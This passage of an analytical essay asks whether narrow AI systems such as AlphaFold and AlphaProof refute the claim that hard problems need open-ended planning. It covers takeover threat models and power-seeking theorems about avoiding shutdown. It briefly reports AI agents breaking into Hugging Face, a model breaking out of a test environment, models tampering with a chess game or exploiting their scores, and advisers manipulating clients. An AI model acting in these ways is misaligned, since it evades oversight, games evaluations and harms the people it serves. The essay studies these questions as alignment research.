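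Dividing a problem in this way can produce solutions that work separately but conflict with one another. Simon quotes an account of how the British navy designed a battleship, in which some fourteen departments helped settle the final details and met to agree on compromises. Each department's task looked well structured, but the process as a whole satisfied none of the six conditions.

AlphaChip likewise gets a well-structured problem only after engineers have decided what the chip should do and divided it into blocks. The engineers can still change the circuit's code if a layout is too slow.

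AlphaChip also shows that whether a problem is well structured depends on the solver. Commercial software evaluates layouts fast enough for an engineer who tries ten, but too slowly for a program that needs to try thousands. The problem therefore met Simon's sixth condition for the engineer, but not for AlphaChip until Google's researchers supplied their quick formula.

Simon imagined a machine for ill structured problems with two parts. One solves the current small problem, and the other detects what has become relevant and changes the problem accordingly. AlphaChip does the first job, and people do the second. Simon expected machines to do both without fundamentally new methods. Critics of the claim about open-ended planning can argue from this that people could divide many hard problems into pieces for narrow systems. Defenders can reply that the part that changes the problem has to be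 able to draw on anything in memory or the outside world, which is much closer to an open-ended search.

### How much of the work people do

Herbert Roitblat (2025) argues in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that people still do nearly all of the difficult work, and he calls this dependence on people "anthropogenic debt". He lists 17 things that people contribute to a language model's problem-solving, including the training data, the number of layers and the prompt. He lists only one contribution from the machine, the adjustment of parameters. In his view, computers mastered chess because someone first thought of representing it as a tree of moves.

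Roitblat's most detailed example is the visual puzzles called Bongard problems. Each shows two groups of six drawings, and the solver has to say what feature the first group shares and the second lacks. In 2018, a developer named Kharagorgiev took a neural network he had already trained on a million images built from 24 basic shapes and trained it to solve an easier version. The network received five drawings from each group and chose which of two more belonged with the first group. Roitblat says most of the system's intelligence was Kharagorgiev's own. That seems fair, because a network that picks one of two drawings never has to name the feature.

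The argument is less convincing for AlphaZero. A count of 17 to one is a poor measure of difficulty, because the single item, adjusting parameters, includes everything AlphaZero learned about openings and sacrifices. In their 2017 preprint, Silver and colleagues listed the knowledge they gave it, which was little more than the rules and a board-shaped format. When they replaced the board-shaped format for moves with a plain list, training was slightly slower but the final result was almost the same. AlphaProof had more help, because Hubert and colleagues added about 100 elementary theorems and some specialized tactics to the library it used.

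Simon and his colleague Allen Newell argued against the view that the real work lies in giving a problem its structure, because then only the first of a series of similar problems would be hard. AlphaFold supports their argument, since knowing how DeepMind posed the problem isn't enough to predict the next protein's shape. But Simon agreed that much of the effort goes into structuring problems and only a fraction into solving them afterward.

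Roitblat then claims that models so dependent on people can't be autonomous or escape control. This doesn't follow, since most of the 17 contributions are decisions that people make before a model runs. OpenAI's developers had made such decisions about the agents that later broke into Hugging Face.

He also wrote that current models couldn't solve problems that need insight and have no known answer. Then, in May 2026, OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bloom had criticized the use of Erdős problems to measure AI progress, but he calls this and two other AI solutions a watershed. These results still depended partly on people, who had posed the problems.

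### Which problems made the list

Every case in the table includes a system from Google or DeepMind, and DeepMind's head looks for problems that suit its methods. If a laboratory considered 100 hard problems and worked on the ten easiest to formalize, it could announce seven successes whether all of the other 90 could be formalized or none could. The cases therefore show that some hard problems can be stated formally, but they provide very little evidence of what share can.

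Terence Tao made a similar complaint about AI mathematics in a 2026 lecture, saying that people announce successes and keep quiet about failures. Adamczewski and Bloom call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". To measure a success rate, Bloom picked 68 conjectures in advance from the 652 Erdős problems still open on his website, choosing those he found most interesting and difficult. Five models each attempted all 68, with a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none.

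The number of statements attempted is also known for the earlier test of AlphaProof Nexus, which solved nine of 353. But the 353 were simply the statements that contributors had already put into Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom add that the nine solutions belong to seven problems, only four of which the system unambiguously resolved.

Stating a problem in Lean is itself a substantial task. The 353 statements came from a library that Google DeepMind maintains, described in *Formal Conjectures* (2026). More than half of the library's statements are in number theory and combinatorics. Contributors have corrected 291 statements that didn't capture the intended problem. Sometimes the original wording was at fault. Erdős problem 978 needed several extra conditions, which people discovered only after repeated attempts to formalize it. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the website's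 wording of that problem was still vague, and Erdős's meaning unclear, when GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle produced their solution.

People can also formalize a larger share of problems as checkers improve. Adamczewski and Bloom say that the vast majority of open problems require a proof of a general statement, not an object that a program can check with little computation. The kind of evaluator AlphaEvolve usually relies on can't check such proofs, but Lean can if its library contains the necessary definitions.

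A fair sample would have to start with problems that people wrote down before anyone knew which ones a machine could handle. Researchers could, for example, draw 100 at random from the aims of all the projects a large science funder supported in one year. Teams with a fixed budget would try to write down the states, the allowed actions and a test of success for each, and would report every failure. The people who posed the problems would then judge whether a high-scoring solution was what they wanted. Without that last step, AlphaChip and GNoME would count as complete successes. Even this sample would lean towards problems that scientists know how to describe in a grant application.

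## Whether the cases refute the claim

Whether narrow systems refute the claim about open-ended planning depends on how strong the claim is. In its universal form, every hard problem requires an open-ended plan search. A more modest form covers only the problems that someone has to solve by acting in the open world. The claim can also be a prediction that machine learning systems trained until they are good enough at hard tasks will by default become able to plan in the open world, whether or not the tasks require it.

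### Every hard problem

AlphaZero, AlphaFold and AlphaProof each refute the claim that every hard problem needs open-ended planning, but it is hard to find anyone who believed a claim that universal. In a 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo remarked that people could already build systems that outperformed humans at quite a few tasks, and that these systems couldn't search generally enough even to try to take over the world. Yudkowsky replied, "Indubitably and indeed, this is so."

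Yudkowsky made a similar concession about mathematics. Human mathematicians pursue goals when they prove small theorems on the way to larger ones, so he thought an artificial mathematician might need something like AlphaZero's search to direct it. But he thought such a search could perhaps be powerful enough even if the system couldn't reflect on itself. A superhuman theorem prover that was "not agentic" would then plausibly be much easier to build. AlphaProof, which combines a neural network with a version of AlphaZero's search, fits this description well, though it is not superhuman.

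The essayist Gwern comes closer to a universal claim in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, where he writes that every sufficiently hard problem "becomes a reinforcement learning problem" and that taking actions makes a system more intelligent. The actions he has in mind include a network's choice of which parts of its input to concentrate on and how long to keep computing. AlphaFold's network makes such choices, so it doesn't refute him. But these choices all happen inside the computer, and a system can make any number of them without considering a plan for acting in the outside world.

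Refuting the universal form of the claim still has some value, because it confirms that the difficulty of curing cancer does not by itself show that the task needs an open-ended planner.

### "Those problems were formalizable"

Defenders of the claim also argue that narrow systems succeeded where people could write down the states, the allowed actions and a test of success, and that the remaining problems are different. This is a good reply if they can tell which problems are formalizable before anyone solves them.

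Limiting the claim to problems that can't be formalized makes it circular if its defenders decide which problems those are only after seeing what narrow systems have solved. If they call a problem formalizable because a narrow system solved it, and unformalizable because none has, no result can prove the claim wrong.

In some of the cases, people could tell that the problem was well defined before any system solved it. CASP had been scoring predicted protein structures since 1994, so the problem had a definite input, output and score decades before AlphaFold 2. Chess also had fixed rules before programs mastered it. Chip floorplanning is more doubtful, because Google's researchers wrote their quick formula for scoring layouts as part of the project.

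A formal statement of a problem, even an old one, doesn't predict when a narrow system will solve it. Most of the open Erdős problems stated in Lean are still unsolved. Yudkowsky recalled that in 2008 some people questioned whether even a superintelligence could solve protein folding. He was sure that one could, but he admitted he could not have predicted that AlphaFold 2 would become possible in 2021, with less general intelligence than a human has.

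Drexler's example of translation is a harder case for the reply. Nobody has formally specified what makes a translation good. Google trained its translation system on tens of millions of sentence pairs, and the task was implicit in those pairs, the training objective and the limits on computing. Knowledge of sport, history and human motives also improves translation, but however much of this knowledge the system contains, it only turns one string of text into another.

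A system can stay narrow without an exact test of success or narrow training, as long as its outputs are limited. Defenders can amend their reply to say that narrow systems work where people can supply either a test or plenty of good examples, but they need to do so before the next success. The amendment seems reasonable, though it concedes many more problems to narrow systems than the original reply did.

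Naming the hard problems in advance avoids this circularity. Yudkowsky did this when Ngo asked how designing molecular machines that assemble themselves into a computer differs from predicting protein structures. Yudkowsky replied that anyone with a specific explanation of why no system can design such machines yet would see that the task requires different kinds of thinking. He also said he would be surprised if a system learned to design them from vast numbers of shallow patterns, without ever learning enough to understand the larger world that contains humans.

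Other writers have made statements that people could turn into tests:

| Problem | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Designing molecular machines | Yudkowsky: by default, the first system able to do this will not be limited to it | A designer with a fixed list of outputs and no training on people, whose machines work in the laboratory |
| Running a company | Ngo: this takes motivation, long-term memory and coherence over long periods, more than mathematics does | Narrow systems that run one successfully with no person or general planner coordinating them |
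| Biomedical research | Drexler: task-focused systems can do it under human direction | Narrow systems that keep solving pieces of the problem while only general planners produce treatments |

Any such test must also define in advance how much human help is allowed. Otherwise, defenders of the claim could credit every success to the people who prepared the problem, and its critics could call an agent with full internet access "narrow" because it worked only on cancer. AlphaFold would pass or fail depending on whether the structures in the Protein Data Bank count as help.

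### Problems that involve the outside world

After discussing theorem provers, Ngo suggested that an AI might solve scientific problems in much the same way. Yudkowsky, who found this "significantly thornier", asked Ngo to predict why. Ngo guessed that a machine can check a proof, while people have to understand and judge a scientific answer. Yudkowsky agreed that this was one factor and added two others.

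A scientist makes up hypotheses about the real world, so an AI scientist has to model that world. Many kinds of science also require new experiments, which the scientist chooses by searching for a setup whose result depends on which hypothesis is true. Suppose a chemist's powder contains little of the compound she wants. The reaction may be slow, or the ingredients may have formed something else that will react no further. If she heats a second batch for three times as long, she should get more of the compound in the first case and about the same amount in the second. To choose this experiment, she has to reason about what her own actions will cause, which Yudkowsky considers a form of planning.

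AlphaFold did not have to run experiments because people had already done them. Yudkowsky allowed for such systems. He thought an AI that studied only observations it had no part in producing, such as data from a particle collider, would be "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science".

A-Lab and the tokamak controllers also change physical things. If the claim is that any problem requiring physical action needs an open-ended plan search, these systems refute it.

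If the claim instead covers only problems for which nobody can list the useful actions beforehand, it is almost true by definition, because a solver has to look beyond any list. Its importance then depends on how many valuable problems are like this, and how often people can divide them into parts whose useful actions can be listed.

Ngo thought the answer was a matter of degree. He argued that some physics is barely distinguishable from mathematics, and that doing good science takes far less influence over the world than running a company. Yudkowsky replied that the amount matters less than the abilities needed for any amount at all. Asking people in the 16th century for one mRNA vaccine, he said, would not be much different from asking them for a hundred million.

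The materials projects give some support to each side of the 2021 exchange. A-Lab worked out why recipes had failed and chose new ones from a limited set of options, so a system can evidently do a little experimental planning without being capable of open-ended planning. But GNoME and A-Lab also had the very problems raised in that exchange. GNoME's energy calculation modeled real crystals incompletely, A-Lab's software couldn't reliably identify which structure the lab had made, and specialists had to judge whether any of the materials were new.

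Drexler expects people to manage larger problems by dividing them, much as Simon's architect does. He describes an engineering service in which one system discusses with the customer what to build and another turns the discussion into technical specifications. Others propose designs, simulate them and score the results. People can compare the finished designs and decide which to build. None of these systems is tasked with improving itself or bringing about a particular state of the world, and any effort a system spent on other goals would make it less efficient.

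Drexler applies the same reasoning to cancer. Soares had warned that a superintelligent system whose only goal was to cure it might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler answers that medical research consists of very different tasks, including modelling cells, running experiments, reviewing proposals and allocating money. Developers have no obvious reason to hand all of this to one system as a single goal.

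A system that only gives advice can still manipulate the people it advises if it gets credit for results. Suppose plan A works 60% of the time when followed, but the client will follow it only half the time. Plan B works 40% of the time when followed, and he will follow it 90% of the time. The overall chance of success is 30% for A and 36% for B. An adviser scored on results would recommend B, or do even better by frightening the client into following A. Drexler proposes scoring advice only on how well it would work if followed. The adviser then recommends A and gains nothing by pressuring the client.

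This removes one incentive to manipulate, but the recommended plan can still be dangerous. *Tools want to become agents* describes a simple case, in which a planner looks for the most effective use of its owner's resources. The planner is one of those resources, so the best plan it finds may be to let the planner act. Drexler would answer that people can reject such a plan, which works as long as they can recognize it.

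Yudkowsky joked that he could easily write a safe program that produces a high-level plan for saving the world. It would print "Hey Richard, go save the world!" His point was that a plan's danger depends on how much the planner had to work out about the world to find it. A short, readable plan may still contain a great deal that people can't check.

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions, with an estimate of its own uncertainty, but would have no goals to pursue in the world. This resembles the collider example, to which Yudkowsky had already responded that he knew of no "pivotal act" that needed only that ability. He uses the term for a step drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His stock example, which he says is not his actual plan,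 is to build tiny machines that melt all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI.

A pivotal act is a much higher standard than usefulness. Ngo expected people to use early advanced AI to create wealth and make scientific advances, and narrow systems have already contributed to both, but they haven't come close to a pivotal act. The two sides can therefore accept the same results on protein structures and proofs and still disagree about whether anyone has yet solved the kind of problem that matters.

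### What people get when they train for hard tasks

Yudkowsky's own position in 2021 was closest to a prediction about training. He thought if the likely successors of then-current systems became sufficiently superhuman at some task, they would be extremely liable to generalize to taking over the world. He expected this to happen more slowly with theorem proving than with the tasks that make money.

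This is a prediction about ability, and a system can have an ability without using it. Yudkowsky granted that a system trained on red cars might never drive a blue one, but he worried that it could as soon as something inside it directed it to. Ngo doubted that systems gain such extra abilities as a by-product of training. He thought a system trained only to answer questions would lack many of the traits that agents need, such as self-awareness, because its training would do little to encourage them.

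The narrow systems mostly fit Ngo's expectation. In 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky roughly agreed that you can recognize shallow learning by giving a system an example slightly outside its training and seeing whether it fails. The tokamak controller failed in this way when it had to hold the same plasma lower in the vessel, and so did AlphaFold 3 when researchers altered the proteins.

Defenders of the claim can reply that the prediction concerns more capable systems than these, and can point to the general models that have taken over much of theorem proving. But those models were broad before they were good at proofs, because developers had trained them on a vast range of text. Their success shows that broad training helps with hard mathematics, but leaves open whether training on hard mathematics makes a system broad.

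The distinction may matter less for safety than for the theory, because the best available prover is a general model, and anyone who uses it also gets its other abilities.

Part of Yudkowsky's forecast now looks less accurate. He suspected that scaling up language models would not by itself lead to general AI, partly because people could make MuZero search more deeply but could not do the same with GPT-3. Today's reasoning models can use more computation on a harder question, so language models now have the kind of adjustable computation he thought a dangerous system would have.

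Gwern argues that competition will push people from tools to agents even if tools are safer. Holden Karnofsky, then a charity evaluator, had used Google Maps as an example of a tool. It scores possible routes and displays the best, and the driver is free to ignore it. Gwern replies that people want to be at their destination, not to get directions. A person who approves each step also slows the system down. If that person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to make a decision, better software can at most double its speed.

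People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", human players choose among moves that computers suggest. According to Gwern, around 2007 games were increasingly decided by the humans' mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

He also argues that agents learn better. AlphaGo reached professional level by learning to predict the moves in human games, and became superhuman only when it played against itself and learned from the consequences of its own moves. An agent can also look for the examples it would learn most from. Gwern adds a short proof that agents can't be worse than tools, because an agent with enough data can learn to only answer questions whenever acting doesn't help.

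The proof leaves out the damage the agent's mistakes cause while it learns, and any harm it can do that a tool cannot. The AlphaGo example is sound, but AlphaGo gained its experience on a Go board. Much of what Gwern calls agency is compatible with a fixed action space, and so is removing people from the loop. For example, nobody approves the TCV controller's commands, but it can only set voltages.

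Drexler expects the incentives to work the other way. Customers pay for a translation or a design, and he sees no compelling reason to build a self-directed general agent to provide it. Leaders wouldn't need to hand over important decisions either, since a system good enough to make excellent decisions could suggest excellent options instead. But Drexler also writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that people will probably build general agents unless someone actively prevents it. In his example, a system with internet access and the goal of moving money into certain accounts could bet on a fall in share prices, then crash a power grid.

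So far, Gwern has been more accurate about what companies would sell. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, says companies build agents because users want them and building them makes business sense. It also claims that AIs become more driven as people train them to be more effective. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of a test environment to repair a faulty test. Drexler has been more accurate about what is technically necessary, since AlphaEvolve and AlphaProof Nexus get good results from general models that can do little more than edit a file.

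### What an open-ended search would find

All of this concerns whether people need, or will build, systems that search the open world. The argument's last step is that such a search finds instrumental strategies. The narrow systems can't test this step directly, but there is some mathematics about it.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies the best course of action across many possible reward functions. In a small example in the same style, an agent stands before two doors. The first leads to a hall from which it can reach any of three end states, A, B or C. The second leads to a hall with only one end state, D. The agent stays in its end state forever and cares only about the reward there.

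Suppose the four rewards are independent random numbers from the same range. Each end state is equally likely to have the highest, so the best policy takes the first door three times in four. For example, there are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the end states. Six put the 4 at D, and the other 18 put it at A, B or C, which are behind the first door.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it by the average reward an agent could get from a state if it acted optimally. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of three averages 0.75 and a single one averages 0.5, so the first hall gives the agent more power. (It is a coincidence that 0.75 is also the chance of taking the first door.)

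Suppose D means "switched off" and A, B and C are things the agent could do if it stayed on. Under most reward functions, the agent then does best by staying on, although none of them includes a term for survival. If the first door led to a thousand end states, the agent would choose the second only once in 1,001 times. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result for environments in which someone can shut the agent down.

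But the result depends on which states the model includes. If A, B, C and D are positions on a chess board, the same calculation shows only that it is good to have more moves available. If no state represents money or an off switch, the result gives no reason to expect the system to seek money or avoid being switched off. AlphaZero's tendency to favour mobile pieces is consistent with this.

The result also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Turner and colleagues note that if it cares only about the next step, and rewards are independent and random, neither direction is more likely to be best. In the example, it would compare the rewards in the two halls and choose each door half the time. This gives some support to Drexler's argument that instrumental strategies are useful only for goals of indefinite scope and duration. A system that has to translate one sentence would waste effort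 acquiring resources. But Drexler acknowledges an old counterexample from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine told to play the best possible game of chess could turn all the matter it can reach into chess-playing hardware.

Real systems don't have random rewards or act optimally. Developers choose the rewards, and they could put the highest one on D. Turner and colleagues make no claim about when AI systems might seek power on a large scale. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result beyond optimal agents to any decision-maker whose choices depend on the expected utility of the outcomes, so an agent that often errs can still lean towards the first door. The result doesn't cover an agent that always takes the second door, whatever its goal.

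In January 2026, Turner used this work to dispute Bensinger's statement that a randomly drawn plan for a hard enough goal would probably kill everyone. Under the theorems, most goals favour similar actions, while Bensinger says that most successful plans for a single goal are dangerous. Turner objects that "most plans" means nothing until someone specifies how likely each plan is. Bensinger weights plans by length, which Turner considers an assumption about how an AI chooses, although Bensinger presents the danger as part of the task itself.

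The world does determine how much requiring safety lowers the chance of success. If the best plan of any kind has a 90% chance of success and the best safe plan has 80%, a system that considers only safe plans gives up ten percentage points. Whether a system will accept that loss depends on how it selects plans. The danger would lie entirely in the task only if no safe plan could succeed, and Turner doesn't think Bensinger believes that. Turner allows that a weaker claim may be true, namely that training hard for success by default produces systems that choose dangerous plans, largely because there are so many such plans.

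One critic answered with an example from physics. Two equal containers of gas are joined by an open sliding door, and someone wants to close it with more than 55% of the particles on the left. She will fail because very few arrangements of the particles are so uneven. With just 1,000 particles, the chance is already below 0.1%. In principle, a device could track the particles and open and shut the door fast enough to sort them, but the explanation still holds for an ordinary person without such a device. The critic was unsure whether AI is like the gas, but thought Turner needed to do more than show that a safer way to select plans is possible.

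The narrow systems provide part of what the critic asked for. Their designers built something like the sorting device, since AlphaZero gives no weight to plans that involve anything outside the game. For agents with more freedom, Palisade's chess experiment supports Turner, because the models could choose from much the same plans and only some tried to tamper with the game. But in the comparison by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, models with more reinforcement learning exploited their scores more often, which is mild evidence for the weaker claim that Turner left open. Neither experiment involved a task nearly as hard as whole-brain emulation, where safe plans may be much rarer.
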